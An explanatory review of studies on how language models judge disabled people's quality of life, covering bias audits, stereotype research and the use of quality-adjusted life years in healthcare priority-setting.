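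Wang and colleagues also found that models give less varied answers than people do. In 100 answers, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scales. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) found the same pattern in six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models predicted life satisfaction from descriptions of 93,901 people in an international survey, and within income groups their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the people's own answers.

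Part of this is unavoidable, because the instructions were to give each person's most likely answer, and best guesses vary less than people's actual answers. Ordinary statistical models had the same problem in Powdthavee's comparison. But the problem matters for disability because quality of life varies so much among disabled people, as the Australian study showed. A model that gives all of them the typical score will underestimate quality of life for some and overestimate it for others, even if its average is right.

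An earlier study comes closer to testing impact bias because it told the models about people's health, which Powdthavee did not. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as their income, work and self-rated health. People in poor health reported being less satisfied with their lives than people in good health, but the models consistently overestimated the difference. Healthy people made the same kind of error in the dialysis experiment.

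However, the models also exaggerated the effects of unemployment and, in most cases, education, and underestimated those of income and a sense of freedom. They may give too much weight to whatever people write about as important, rather than having a particular bias about illness. Poor self-rated health is also not the same as disability, since many people with serious disabilities rate their health as good. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are well out of date.

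Pataranutaporn and colleagues think such errors arise because models rely on similarities in wording. To test this, they showed the models invented research in which, for instance, hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion had opposite effects on life satisfaction. They then asked about situations worded somewhere between the two. In three of the four models, the predictions shifted gradually as the wording moved from one description to the other, although the invented research didn't cover the cases in between. If models treat disability in the same way, they could extend a bleak forecast for a well-known condition to a rare one with a similar description.

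### Whose preferences a model follows

A model can predict very well what people want in general and still be wrong about a minority. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of invented life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships, income and the age and cause of death. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, also chose between the lives in the same pairs.

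Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22 (61% agreement minus 39% disagreement). GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. The model agreed with a person roughly 66% of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and roughly 68% when it reasoned first (0.36).

One reason is that people were much less consistent than GPT-5.4. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. The other reason is that the model usually made the same choice as the majority. After allowing for random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the life most people prefer in 86% to 92% of pairs, and that an average of 20% of people prefer the other life.

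A model best predicts the views of a randomly chosen American by following the majority. But if most people overestimate how bad life with a disability is, a model that follows them closely will repeat the error, and its high overall accuracy will hide this. This is an inference, since the study did not test disabled people as a group. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge more generally that models may replicate "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences".

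The experiment did vary health, in a limited way. Some stories said that the person had been in good health before any final illness. This statement influenced GPT-5.4's choices 3.6 to 4.7 times as much as it influenced people's, but the estimate for people was so imprecise that the true effect on them could be zero. The ratio is therefore little evidence that the model overvalues health.

GPT-5.4's predictions did not meaningfully improve when the researchers told it each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when they also added the participant's attitudes to matters such as money, work and a long life. This would be expected if, as they point out, many training texts contain little information about their writers. The researchers did not try adding a disability to the participant descriptions.

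Preferring one life to another is also different from predicting happiness, as the colostomy patients' answers in the previous section showed. GPT-5.4 could match people's preferences about disability perfectly and still be wrong about how satisfied disabled people are.

### When models are too cheerful

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) found that language models writing as disabled people sounded happier than disabled people do, which suggests that models don't only repeat outsiders' gloomy view of disability. The study prompted three models to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post. The prompts named blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy, depression or just "a disability", and asked for topics such as the day's activities or emotions. The researchers compared the 1,080 posts with about 1,250 that disabled people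 had written on Reddit.

One program scored the emotional tone of the words in each post. It rated between 96.4% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but 53.1% of the real posts as negative. Another program found signs of moderate or severe depression in almost half of the real posts, but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when that model was writing as a person with depression.

The vocabulary also differed, with words such as "journey", "community" and "grateful" typical of the models and "job", "pain", "school" and "doctor" typical of the real posts. The models tended to produce stories in which a challenge leads to growth and then acceptance, while many Reddit users described exhaustion or frustration without such an ending.

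This is overcorrection, in which a model avoids a negative stereotype but produces an unrealistically positive picture. It competes with the simple explanation that models absorb outsiders' pessimism. The two explanations predict opposite errors, which would cause different harms. Pessimistic answers might lead a family to give up on treatment too early, while overly positive ones might tell a man in constant pain that his pain is a source of strength.

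The comparison probably exaggerates how unrealistic the models' posts are. People often turn to a forum when something is wrong, whereas the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves, which encourages a cheerful tone. About 200 of the real posts came from a forum for depression. Even if all of those were negative, about 44% of the others would be too, still a far higher share than among the models' posts. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of Mixtral, all now old. No disabled people judged whether the posts were realistic.

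Bombieri and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the cheerfulness, because raters and safety rules discourage anything that might offend. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same models before and after post-training. The pretraining text could also be responsible. Outsiders write many stories in which a disabled person's courage inspires everyone else, a genre that critics call "inspiration porn". A model that copied these stories would be both idealizing disability and imitating outsiders.

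### How pessimism and idealization can coexist

The same study also found a negative bias. The models' posts were almost all positive, whether the prompt mentioned disability or asked only for a post by "a person". But in all three models, the posts about disability had fewer words associated with joy and more associated with sadness than the posts by "a person". They also had fewer words about careers and entertainment.

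In a hypothetical example, people without a disability rate their lives at 6 out of 10 on average and people with a certain disability rate theirs at 5.5, while a model estimates 8 and 6.5. The model is too optimistic about both groups, but it also triples the difference between them, from 0.5 to 1.5 points. A researcher could correctly report idealization by comparing the model's 6.5 with the real 5.5, or pessimism by comparing it with the model's own 8.

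Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, had four models fill in a questionnaire as a person living in the United States, 200 times each. The models' average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 7.4 to 8.1, well above the 5.96 in a real American survey. When the prompt specified a person with a disability, every model gave lower scores. The lowest average was 4.3, from Google's Gemma 3, which had averaged 7.4 when the prompt didn't mention disability.

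This comes close to asking a model to estimate disabled people's life satisfaction. But Bombieri and Rospocher did not compare the scores with those of real disabled people, so we can't tell whether 4.3 is too low for the people the model described. The invented disabled people also tended to be older, less educated and poorer, and more of them were divorced. Some of the drop in satisfaction may be due to those details, although the models made those up too.

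The type of request may also matter. *AccessEval* (2025) examined answers to questions that mention a disability, rather than posts written in a disabled person's voice, and found them more negative in tone than answers to neutral questions. The same chatbot might write an uplifting post as the man from the diving accident and then give his doctor a bleak forecast, so a test of only one task would miss any bias in the other.

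### Assumptions behind friendly wording

An outsider's view can also persist in text that sounds considerate. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play four characters working together on a group task. One character was autistic, and the researchers rotated that role among the four, running 30 simulations for each arrangement. After each conversation, they interviewed all the characters about how it had gone.

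In the interviews, the non-autistic characters came across as responsible for accommodating the autistic one, who seemed to be struggling and in need of explicit understanding. This portrayal attributes the whole difficulty to the autistic character, even though it sounds kind. Park and colleagues contrast it with the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. They cite research in which non-autistic people misread autistic people's facial expressions and intentions.

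A measure of emotional tone could easily miss this assumption, since an offer of help is a positive statement. The experiment used only one small model, which played every character, and had no comparison group of real people. It also concerned social ability rather than quality of life. But anyone who assumes that a person will always depend on others may then assume that the person's life is worse.

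Developers' own tests can also contain such assumptions. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, examined 900 questions from three widely used tests of common sense. In one question, the official answer is that a light breakfast before work helps a person avoid a "full stomach". For someone with long COVID, which often causes digestive problems, "indigestion" may be the better answer.

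Five of the researchers, some of whom had autism, long COVID or impaired vision, marked questions whose official answer would be very unlikely for someone with one of these disabilities. At least one annotator with the relevant disability marked about 15% of the questions, but the questions that both annotators with a given disability marked never exceeded 2% in any of the three tests. One reason for the disagreement may be that glasses corrected the annotators' impaired vision in most situations, so the problems they ran into depended on what they did.

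Halevy and colleagues also told three models that the person in each question had one of the disabilities, to see whether the models changed their answers where a disabled annotator had objected. On a measure where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5 scored between 34% and 55%, depending on the test and the disability. The most common failure was keeping the official answer when an annotator thought it no longer applied. Because the annotators agreed so little, some of these apparent failures may be reasonable answers.

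The study did not examine whether such tests make models worse. But a developer who uses them to choose between two versions of a model has a reason to prefer the one that answers "full stomach", and no score shows that this answer suits some people better than others.

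## What audits of language models find about disability

Auditors test a language model by asking it many questions and scoring the answers. Audits about disability can measure the tone of an answer, the stereotypes in it, the quality of the help it gives, and the model's estimate of how good a disabled person's life is.

Suppose the man from the diving accident taught history, and his wife asks a chatbot whether he could teach again. An answer full of words like "tragic" has a negative tone. An answer that assumes other people will now make his decisions relies on a stereotype. An answer that never mentions voice-controlled software is unhelpful, even if it sounds warm. She might also ask how satisfied he is likely to be with his life in five years. If the chatbot's answer is 3 out of 10, and people with such injuries rate their own lives at 6 on average, its estimate is too low.

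Only the last error is quality-of-life bias in the strict sense. The others can occur without it, since a chatbot could recommend useless software and still correctly predict how satisfied the man will be.

No published study appears to have compared a model's estimate of life satisfaction among people with a particular disability to both what those people report and what people without the disability predict. Existing audits mostly examine tone, stereotypes and help, so their evidence about quality of life is indirect.

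### The same question with and without a disability

A counterfactual audit changes one detail of a case and records whether the model's output changes. *AccessEval*, an audit of this kind, found a more negative tone in answers to questions that mention a disability. Its researchers, at the software company Oracle, started with 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. They wrote a version of each question for each of nine types of disability, which added 2,106 questions. For example, "What should I know before going on a cruise?" has a counterpart about a traveler with mobility impairments. They put all the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

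Three programs scored the answers. One measured tone by adding up scores from a list of positive and negative words. Another classified how favorably the text portrayed people. The third, a language model called Qwen2.5-72B, marked each answer out of 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

The researchers then counted how often the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the neutral one. If the neutral answer got 8 out of 10 from the judge, for instance, the other counted as worse at 7.6 or below. These are the results for five of the nine types of disability, across all models and subjects:

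| Disability in the question | Pairs with worse tone | Pairs with worse portrayal | Pairs with worse help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67% | 61% | 42% |
| Mobility | 62% | 63% | 42% |
| Speech | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Vision | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Mental health and behavior | 44% | 47% | 37% |

For healthcare questions, across all nine disabilities, the figures were 56% for tone, 51% for portrayal and 43% for help.

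*AccessEval* describes the answers about hearing as "over 67% more negative", but 67% is the share of pairs in which the tone got worse, not the size of the change. The figures also leave out the pairs in which the answer to the disability question was better. Any two answers differ somewhat by chance, so some pairs would get worse even if the models had no bias. If help got worse in 43% of pairs and better in 40%, the models would be treating the two kinds of question about equally, but they would not be if help got better in only 5%.

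Average scores were significantly lower for the disability questions in all 21 models, which suggests that the bias is real. However, the researchers compared each neutral answer with nine others, so one unusually good neutral answer could make nine pairs look worse. The significance tests may overstate how certain the result is, and they do not show whether the average drop was large enough for a user to notice.

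The clearest failures were in the quality of help. Some answers recommended Braille or audio descriptions to people with hearing impairments, and one invented a credit card program for people with mental health conditions. Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors, but their tone was no better. The researchers also added a list of suitable technologies for each disability to the prompts of two small models. This helped in some subjects, but in healthcare it slightly lowered five of the six scores. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025), a related audit, examined how deeply models' answers cover the same nine types of disability, and coverage was uneven there too.

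The results for tone are harder to interpret, because a more negative answer may be more accurate. A wheelchair user planning a cruise needs to know that some ports have steps and some cabins have narrow doors, so an accurate answer will contain more words like "difficult" and "barrier" than an answer for someone who can walk.

Tone is also a poor guide to how well people are living. In the Australian study by Hashmi and colleagues, people with psychosocial disabilities were much more likely to have a persistently low quality of life than people with sensory disabilities such as deafness. Yet the models' tone worsened least often in answers about mental health and most often in answers about hearing, the opposite of what we would expect if tone reflected quality of life. This does not mean that the models would underestimate deaf people's life satisfaction. *AccessEval* suggests that models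 are more cautious about mental health because developers moderate what models say about it.

### What disabled annotators count as harm

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) relied on disabled people to identify harmful answers. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and developed a list of twelve kinds of harm. They then wrote 175 prompts, each aimed at one kind. Eighty-one were benign questions that a user might ask in good faith, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. The other 94 were adversarial prompts that pushed the model toward a harmful answer, such as by asking why people with visual impairments should not vote.

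Three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4) answered every prompt, giving 525 answers. The four annotators had experience of disability themselves. Two of them labeled each answer as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

The annotators agreed on 382 answers and considered 17.5% of these harmful. After a fifth person settled the other 143, the share of answers considered harmful was 23.6% overall and 13.9% for benign prompts. In one case, a model advised a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for everything that could go wrong outside, and the model gave a comprehensive list.

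Because the researchers wrote the prompts to find failures, these rates do not measure how often disabled people get harmful answers in everyday use. The overall rate also depends heavily on how the fifth person judged the disputed answers. It would be about 13% if all of those answers were safe and 40% if all were harmful. The fifth person had experience in finding faults in AI systems but not of living with a disability, and Kim and colleagues report that this person noticed fewer subtle harms than annotators with the relevant disability did.

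The annotators disagreed most about pity and glorification. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.31 overall but was only 0.09 for this category. One person may find it condescending when a chatbot calls a blind runner "inspiring", while another may take it as an ordinary compliment.

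That category had only 11 prompts and 33 answers, so the estimate is imprecise. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the answers are safe, even if the annotators agree about most of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that the low agreement reflects real disagreement among disabled people about pity rather than vague instructions, because the same instructions produced much better agreement on physical harm. That is plausible, but dangerous advice is probably easier to recognize than pity under any instructions.

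This disagreement matters because an audit that treats pity as a sign of quality-of-life bias could get a different result with different annotators, even if all of them were disabled. Asking people to rate their own lives avoids this problem because it doesn't require them to agree about how a model's answer sounds.

The annotators' backgrounds may have affected other results too. They tended to give the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disabilities, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their team had no direct experience of being deaf. After the disputes were settled, 37.3% of answers to prompts about vision were harmful, compared with 17.5% for prompts about neurodiversity and learning. Phi-4, Microsoft's own model, had the lowest rate of the three at 16.0%, compared with 22.9% for Grok-3 and 32.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. The annotators did not know which answers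 were Phi-4's, so they could not have deliberately favored it.

None of the twelve kinds of harm is an inaccurate estimate of a disabled person's quality of life. One benign prompt asks a closely related question, whether amputations leave people "less than whole", and both annotators labeled a model's answer to it as harmful. But a model could say that amputees are whole and still greatly underestimate how satisfied they are with their lives.

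### Stereotypes in descriptions and stories

Researchers had found stereotypes about disability in chatbots by 2024. Amplitude, a magazine for amputees, reported on a study in the *Archives of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation* in which ChatGPT and Google's Gemini described people with and without disabilities. Both models gave disabled people significantly fewer favorable qualities and significantly more limitations. Some of the extra limitations may have been accurate, since being unable to walk is a limitation. The difference in favorable qualities is harder to justify, because losing a leg doesn't make anyone less kind or funny.

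*Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study by Special Olympics and Oregon State University, tested five models. The models wrote roughly 25,000 short stories about everyday activities such as crossing a street, playing a sport or working at a job. According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*, half the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five models, then analyzed the stories for signs of bias.

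All five models portrayed characters with intellectual disabilities as more dependent and childlike, and gave them more supervision and less say in decisions. The models also made these characters younger, even when the prompt did not mention age. The characters were more often a source of inspiration, but the stories showed more hesitation about including them.

Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026), the organization's announcement of the results, says that stories about people with intellectual disabilities were in some cases more than 100 times as likely to have a paternalistic tone. A ratio that large can arise when the trait is almost absent from the comparison group, and paternalistic stories about adults with no diagnosis are presumably very rare. If 1 in 1,000 stories about people with no diagnosis were paternalistic, and 1 in 10 stories about people with an intellectual disability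 were, the ratio would be 100, although 90% of the stories about people with an intellectual disability would not be paternalistic.

More help in the stories is not necessarily a stereotype either. Intellectual disability by definition involves difficulty with some everyday skills, so accurate stories would include more support on average. Special Olympics responds that many people with intellectual disabilities live independently and don't need a caregiver to make their decisions. That is a good objection to stories in which nearly everyone has a caregiver, but the researchers compared the stories with stories about other people, not with how people with intellectual disabilities actually live. To show how much the models exaggerate, they would need to know, for example, what share of employed people with intellectual disabilities have a supervisor beside them at work. The childlike portrayal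 is easier to criticize, since people with intellectual disabilities spend most of their lives as adults.

People who need help can still have good lives. A woman whose sister helps her with money, for example, may be very satisfied with hers. Stereotypes about dependence could contribute to quality-of-life bias, but the stories do not measure that bias. Their mixture of inspiration and reluctance resembles the mixed picture that Bombieri and colleagues found in social media posts.

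These audits examine what models write, but others test the decisions they make. The same Amplitude article describes a study in which ChatGPT ranked resumes lower when they listed disability-related achievements. Similar experiments in medicine have models rank patients.

### Whether the scoring programs are biased

A program that measures tone can be biased against disabled people even when the text it scores is not. *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) describes Penn State University research that found such bias in commercial sentiment and toxicity tools. One way to check for it is to compare the scores of sentences such as "My neighbor is a teacher" and "My neighbor is a deaf teacher". Neither is sad, so if the second gets a lower score, the tool is biased.

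A word list may count "loss" as negative wherever it appears, including in "hearing loss", a phrase that an answer about deafness is likely to contain. In an audit that compares answers with and without a disability, this fault would look exactly like bias in the model. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their study of imitation by removing words that named the identity before comparing answers. That would not remove every related word, but it would prevent the name of a disability from lowering the score.

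A language model used as a judge can account for context better than a word list can, but it may share the bias of the model it is judging. If both are biased toward treating a man with tetraplegia as unable to teach, the judge will give a high score to an answer that tells him to retire. This risk is most obvious in the study of stories, where GPT-4-Turbo analyzed its own stories along with those of the other models, though it did detect paternalism in them.

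*AccessEval* checked its judge against human annotators on a sample of answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the judge and the annotators ranked the answers in the same order. This is good evidence that the judge can recognize an irrelevant or incomplete answer as well as a person can. It is weaker evidence that the judge can detect assumptions many people share, because if the annotators' scores and the judge's scores both reflect an outsider's view of disability, they will agree and both be wrong.

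An automated judge's errors may not all go in the same direction. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared AI ratings of comments with disabled people's ratings. Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did. But GPT-4, Claude and Llama overrated how ableist comments were (how much they demeaned disabled people), especially when the comments were not ableist at all. Researchers therefore can't correct an automated judge by adding the same amount to every score.

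In the Microsoft study, Kim and colleagues also ran two automated filters, one for general harmful content and one for hate speech. The filters flagged only 1% and 2% of the answers that people had labeled harmful. These low rates are unsurprising, since dangerous advice, such as telling someone to touch a hot pan, can contain no insult. A developer who relied on these filters would miss nearly all of the harms the study found.

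### A direct test of quality-of-life bias

A direct test would use three numbers, all on the same scale and all about the same disability. *S* is the average rating that insiders give their own lives, *P* is the average that outsiders predict, and *M* is the model's estimate. The share of the outsiders' error that the model reproduces is then:

(*S* − *M*) / (*S* − *P*)

Here is an example with invented numbers. People with a certain disability rate their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10, and people without it predict 4.5, so the outsiders' estimate is 2.5 points too low. A model that estimates 5 is 2 points too low. Dividing 2 by 2.5 gives 0.8, which means that the model reproduces 80% of the outsiders' error. With the same *S* and *P*, other estimates would give these results:

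| Model's estimate | Share | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 | More optimistic than insiders |
| 7 | 0 | Same as insiders |
| 5 | 0.8 | Most of the outsiders' error |
| 4.5 | 1 | Same as outsiders |
| 4 | 1.2 | More pessimistic than outsiders |

A negative share would suggest overcorrection. The share is useful only when outsiders are clearly wrong, because dividing by a very small gap produces extreme values. If insiders reported 7, outsiders predicted 6.8 and the model estimated 6.5, the share would be 2.5, even though the model would be off by only half a point.

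The test measures the size of an error but doesn't identify its cause. A share of 0.8 could arise because the model copied its estimate from outsiders' writing, or because it associates the disability with poverty or unemployment and lowers its estimate for that reason. Finding the cause would take further experiments, such as stating the person's income and job and checking whether the estimate changes.

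#### The closest existing study

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It is the journal version of the research in which four models exaggerated the effect of poor health on life satisfaction. An example prompt in the preprint lists facts about a survey participant, such as age, education, work and health, and the model then estimates how satisfied the person is with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers could compare each estimate with an insider's rating, the participant's own answer.

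The models' estimates were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical formula fitted to other participants' answers. The models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and also grew toward both ends of the health scale. The estimates were therefore least reliable for some of the people whose quality of life a doctor is most likely to ask about.

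This is only a partial test, because the survey measured self-rated health rather than disability and didn't ask healthy people to predict the answers of people in poor health. Without those predictions, we can't tell whether the models exaggerate more or less than people would. Other studies are also incomplete: the survey of emergency staff had outsiders' expectations and insiders' answers but didn't test a model, and Bombieri and Rospocher's questionnaire study had only models' scores.

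#### Why the test needs a comparison group

A model may also be too optimistic or pessimistic about everyone. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 scenarios in ten languages. When judging how likely events were, 14 models leaned toward optimism and two, both from Anthropic, leaned toward pessimism. A similar tendency in judgments of life satisfaction, which the scenarios did not cover, could hide a bias about disability.

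The share can be 0, which suggests no bias, even when a model overestimates how much a disability lowers life satisfaction. Suppose that in the invented example, people without the disability rate their lives at 7.5 and people with it rate theirs at 7, a difference of 0.5 points. If the model estimates 9 for the first group and 7 for the second, the share is 0 because the estimate for people with the disability is correct, but the difference between the two estimates is 2 points.

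Outsiders rate their own lives at 7.5 and predict 4.5 with the disability. This predicted drop of 3 points overstates the actual effect by 2.5 points, which is their impact bias. The model's impact bias is 1.5 points, so it reproduces 60% of the outsiders' exaggeration (1.5 / 2.5).

Both versions are useful. If the family of the man in the diving accident asks how satisfied he is likely to be, the accuracy of the estimate they hear matters. The difference between estimates matters when a system compares him with a patient who has no disability.

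#### How to run it

Some of the necessary data already exist. A researcher could give a model the description of a dialysis patient's life and the question that Riis and colleagues gave healthy people. The patients' average mood was 0.70 and healthy people predicted −0.38, so a model that estimated 0.16 would have reproduced half of the error. The study also recorded healthy people's own mood, so it could provide the comparison group.

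The published result of this experiment may be in the models' training data. A model that reproduces it could give the right answer for dialysis without being accurate about other conditions, so a better test would use surveys published after developers trained the model.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show biased associations in a word association test. A model that gives an accurate rating in answer to a survey question may therefore not be as accurate when responding to other requests.

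To check this, a test could also ask the model for the kind of text that doctors and families request. Volunteers would read it and rate how satisfied they expect the patient to be, from 0 to 10. Their average could replace the model's own number in the formula. It would reflect both what the volunteers took from the text and what they already believed about disability. To separate the two, a second group could make the same prediction without reading the text.

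## When quality of life may count in deciding who gets care

Even if a hospital or health service can accurately estimate a patient's quality of life, whether it may use that estimate to decide who gets treatment depends on the kind of decision, the law and what is fair, which people have long argued about.

### Four grounds for priority

Suppose the man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia ten years after his diving accident. Staff could rank him against other patients on four grounds.

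| Ground | Question | Where it usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | How soon will he come to harm without care? | Ordinary emergency triage |
| Chance of survival | How likely is treatment to save him? | Severe shortages |
| Length of benefit | How long would he live afterward? | Some plans for severe shortages, and funding decisions |
| Quality of the life saved | How good would those years be? | Mainly funding decisions |

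Emergency departments usually sort patients by how urgently they need care, because they expect to treat everyone and only need to decide who can safely wait. The man's disability would probably move him up this queue, since pneumonia can quickly become dangerous for someone who cannot breathe or cough unaided. In a severe shortage, the same disability could move him down, because it may lower his chance of survival.

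Disability can therefore affect a patient's rank even if nobody judges how good the patient's life is. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014), in *Disability, discrimination and death*, cite a study of children in intensive care in which 70% of those with severe disabilities survived, compared with 90% of those with mild or no disability. A rule that maximizes survivors would favor the second group on average. Of the four grounds, only quality of life directly counts a poor opinion of disabled life, but such an opinion can also distort the others. For instance, a doctor who expects a patient to have a bad life may underestimate that patient's chance of survival.

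Doctors and families also consider quality of life when nothing is scarce, to decide whether treatment is good for the patient. Wilkinson and Savulescu report that concern about a child's future quality of life is a reason for as many as a third to a half of decisions to limit life-saving treatment in newborn intensive care in Australia, northern Europe and the United States. These decisions don't rank one patient against another. The physician who spoke about Michael Hickson made the same kind of judgment, since he cited Hickson's quality of life, not a lack of ventilators.

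### How the public sets the weights

Funding bodies usually account for quality of life by using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0. The method treats equal gains on this scale as equally valuable, so raising one person from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as raising another from 0.6 to 0.8.

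In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It prefers weights from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five answers to each question, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible health states. The general public determines the value of the states that patients report.

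The latest British weights come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers interviewed 1,200 adults from across the United Kingdom, each of whom valued ten health states by a method called time trade-off. A participant might decide how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with severe mobility problems. If the answer is six, the weight is 0.6. The researchers then used a statistical model to calculate weights for all the states from these answers. The worst state got −0.567, which means the public considers it worse than being dead.

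Most participants were presumably outsiders, so impact bias could lower the weights. But a weight below 1 is not in itself evidence of bias, because insiders make such trades too. Colostomy patients, for example, would give up 18 months out of ten years, which implies a weight of 0.85. To test whether the public's weights are too low, researchers should compare them with insiders' answers to the same trade-off question, not with insiders' ratings of their happiness.

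A single weight also hides disagreement. Suppose five people value a disability at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6, but the median is 0.9, which is also the value most of them chose. Health economists normally design value sets to estimate the mean, and *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* examines what would change if they used the median or another quantile instead.

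Asking only disabled people would not remove this problem. Dowie (2026), in *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, cites a British study in which age, religion, self-rated health and other characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in how people valued health states. Dowie proposes that doctors work out each patient's weights during a consultation. That could help a patient choose between treatments, but a funding body still needs one set of weights for everyone.

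### What a higher weight changes

Two patients need the last available ventilator. Patient A would live for ten more years with a disability that the public rates at 0.6 of full health, and patient B would live for eight more years in full health. Saving A produces 6 QALYs and saving B produces 8, so the calculation favors B. If people with A's disability rate it at 0.9 and the calculation uses their rating, saving A produces 9 QALYs and the calculation favors A. The two patients tie at a rating of 0.8.

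Now suppose a new treatment could cure A's disability. The higher weight makes this cure look less valuable, because there is less to gain.

| Benefit to patient A over ten years | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving A's life, with the disability | 6 QALYs | 9 QALYs |
| Curing the disability | 4 QALYs | 1 QALY |

The two benefits add up to ten QALYs whatever the weight, so counting A's life for more means counting the cure for less. If the cure costs £100,000, that is £25,000 per QALY at the public's weight and £100,000 per QALY at the self-reported weight. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so A could be denied the cure if the self-reported weight is used. The same would be true of a treatment that prevents the disability.

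Something similar happened in Britain this year. NICE switched to the new weights in August, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), a page from the drug industry's trade association. The new weights are mostly higher than the old ones, which date from the 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports how the change affected 39 past decisions when researchers recalculated them. Value for money improved in all 17 decisions on cancer medicines and in 7 of 11 on medicines that extend life in other conditions. But it worsened in all 11 decisions on medicines that improve quality of life without extending it, such as those for migraine, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnea.

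The researchers selected the 39 decisions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold for other treatments. The new weights also come from the public's valuations rather than disabled people's. But the example shows that the reverse effect is a practical problem. NICE expects a disproportionate adverse effect on some disabled people and plans to train its committees to recognize it and use the flexibility they have.

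Higher weights can also make a condition look less severe. NICE multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition causes a large enough loss of future health. The new weights lowered the multiplier from 1.7 to 1.2 in one decision, on a treatment for children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that progressively weakens the muscles. However, only 2 of the 57 decisions tested changed.

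One alternative described by the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, is the equal value of life years gained, which counts each added year of life the same for everyone. Saving patient A would count as ten years and saving B as eight, while curing A's disability could still count as 4 QALYs at the public's weight. This avoids both problems but is inconsistent, because it counts saving A with the disability the same as saving A in full health, yet values the difference between those outcomes at 4 QALYs.

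### Whether accurate weights can discriminate

Suppose everyone, including people in constant severe pain, agrees on a weight of 0.6 for life in that condition. The calculation would still favor saving someone who would live eight healthy years over someone who would live ten painful ones. Many disability advocates object to this even when the weight is right. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), an American advocacy group, argues in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that the QALY devalues life with a disability and violates the law, even when analysts use it alongside the equal-value method.

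Wilkinson and Savulescu quote Dan Brock, who wrote that giving weight to a disability's effects on length or quality of life would conflict with "the equal moral worth of persons". John Harris argues that two people who both want to live have equally strong claims to rescue. On this view, a patient in pain is already worse off, and the pain cannot also be a reason to let that patient die.

Wilkinson and Savulescu disagree. They discuss cases where treatment would probably be in a newborn's interests and the parents want it, but there is not enough money or equipment. Their argument starts with an infant, Betty, who needs one of two operations. Both cost the same and give her the same chance of a normal lifespan, but one would leave her with cerebral palsy and cognitive impairment. Her doctor should clearly choose the other. If quality of life is a reason to choose between operations for one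 infant, they argue, it is also a reason to choose between two infants when the doctor can treat only one.

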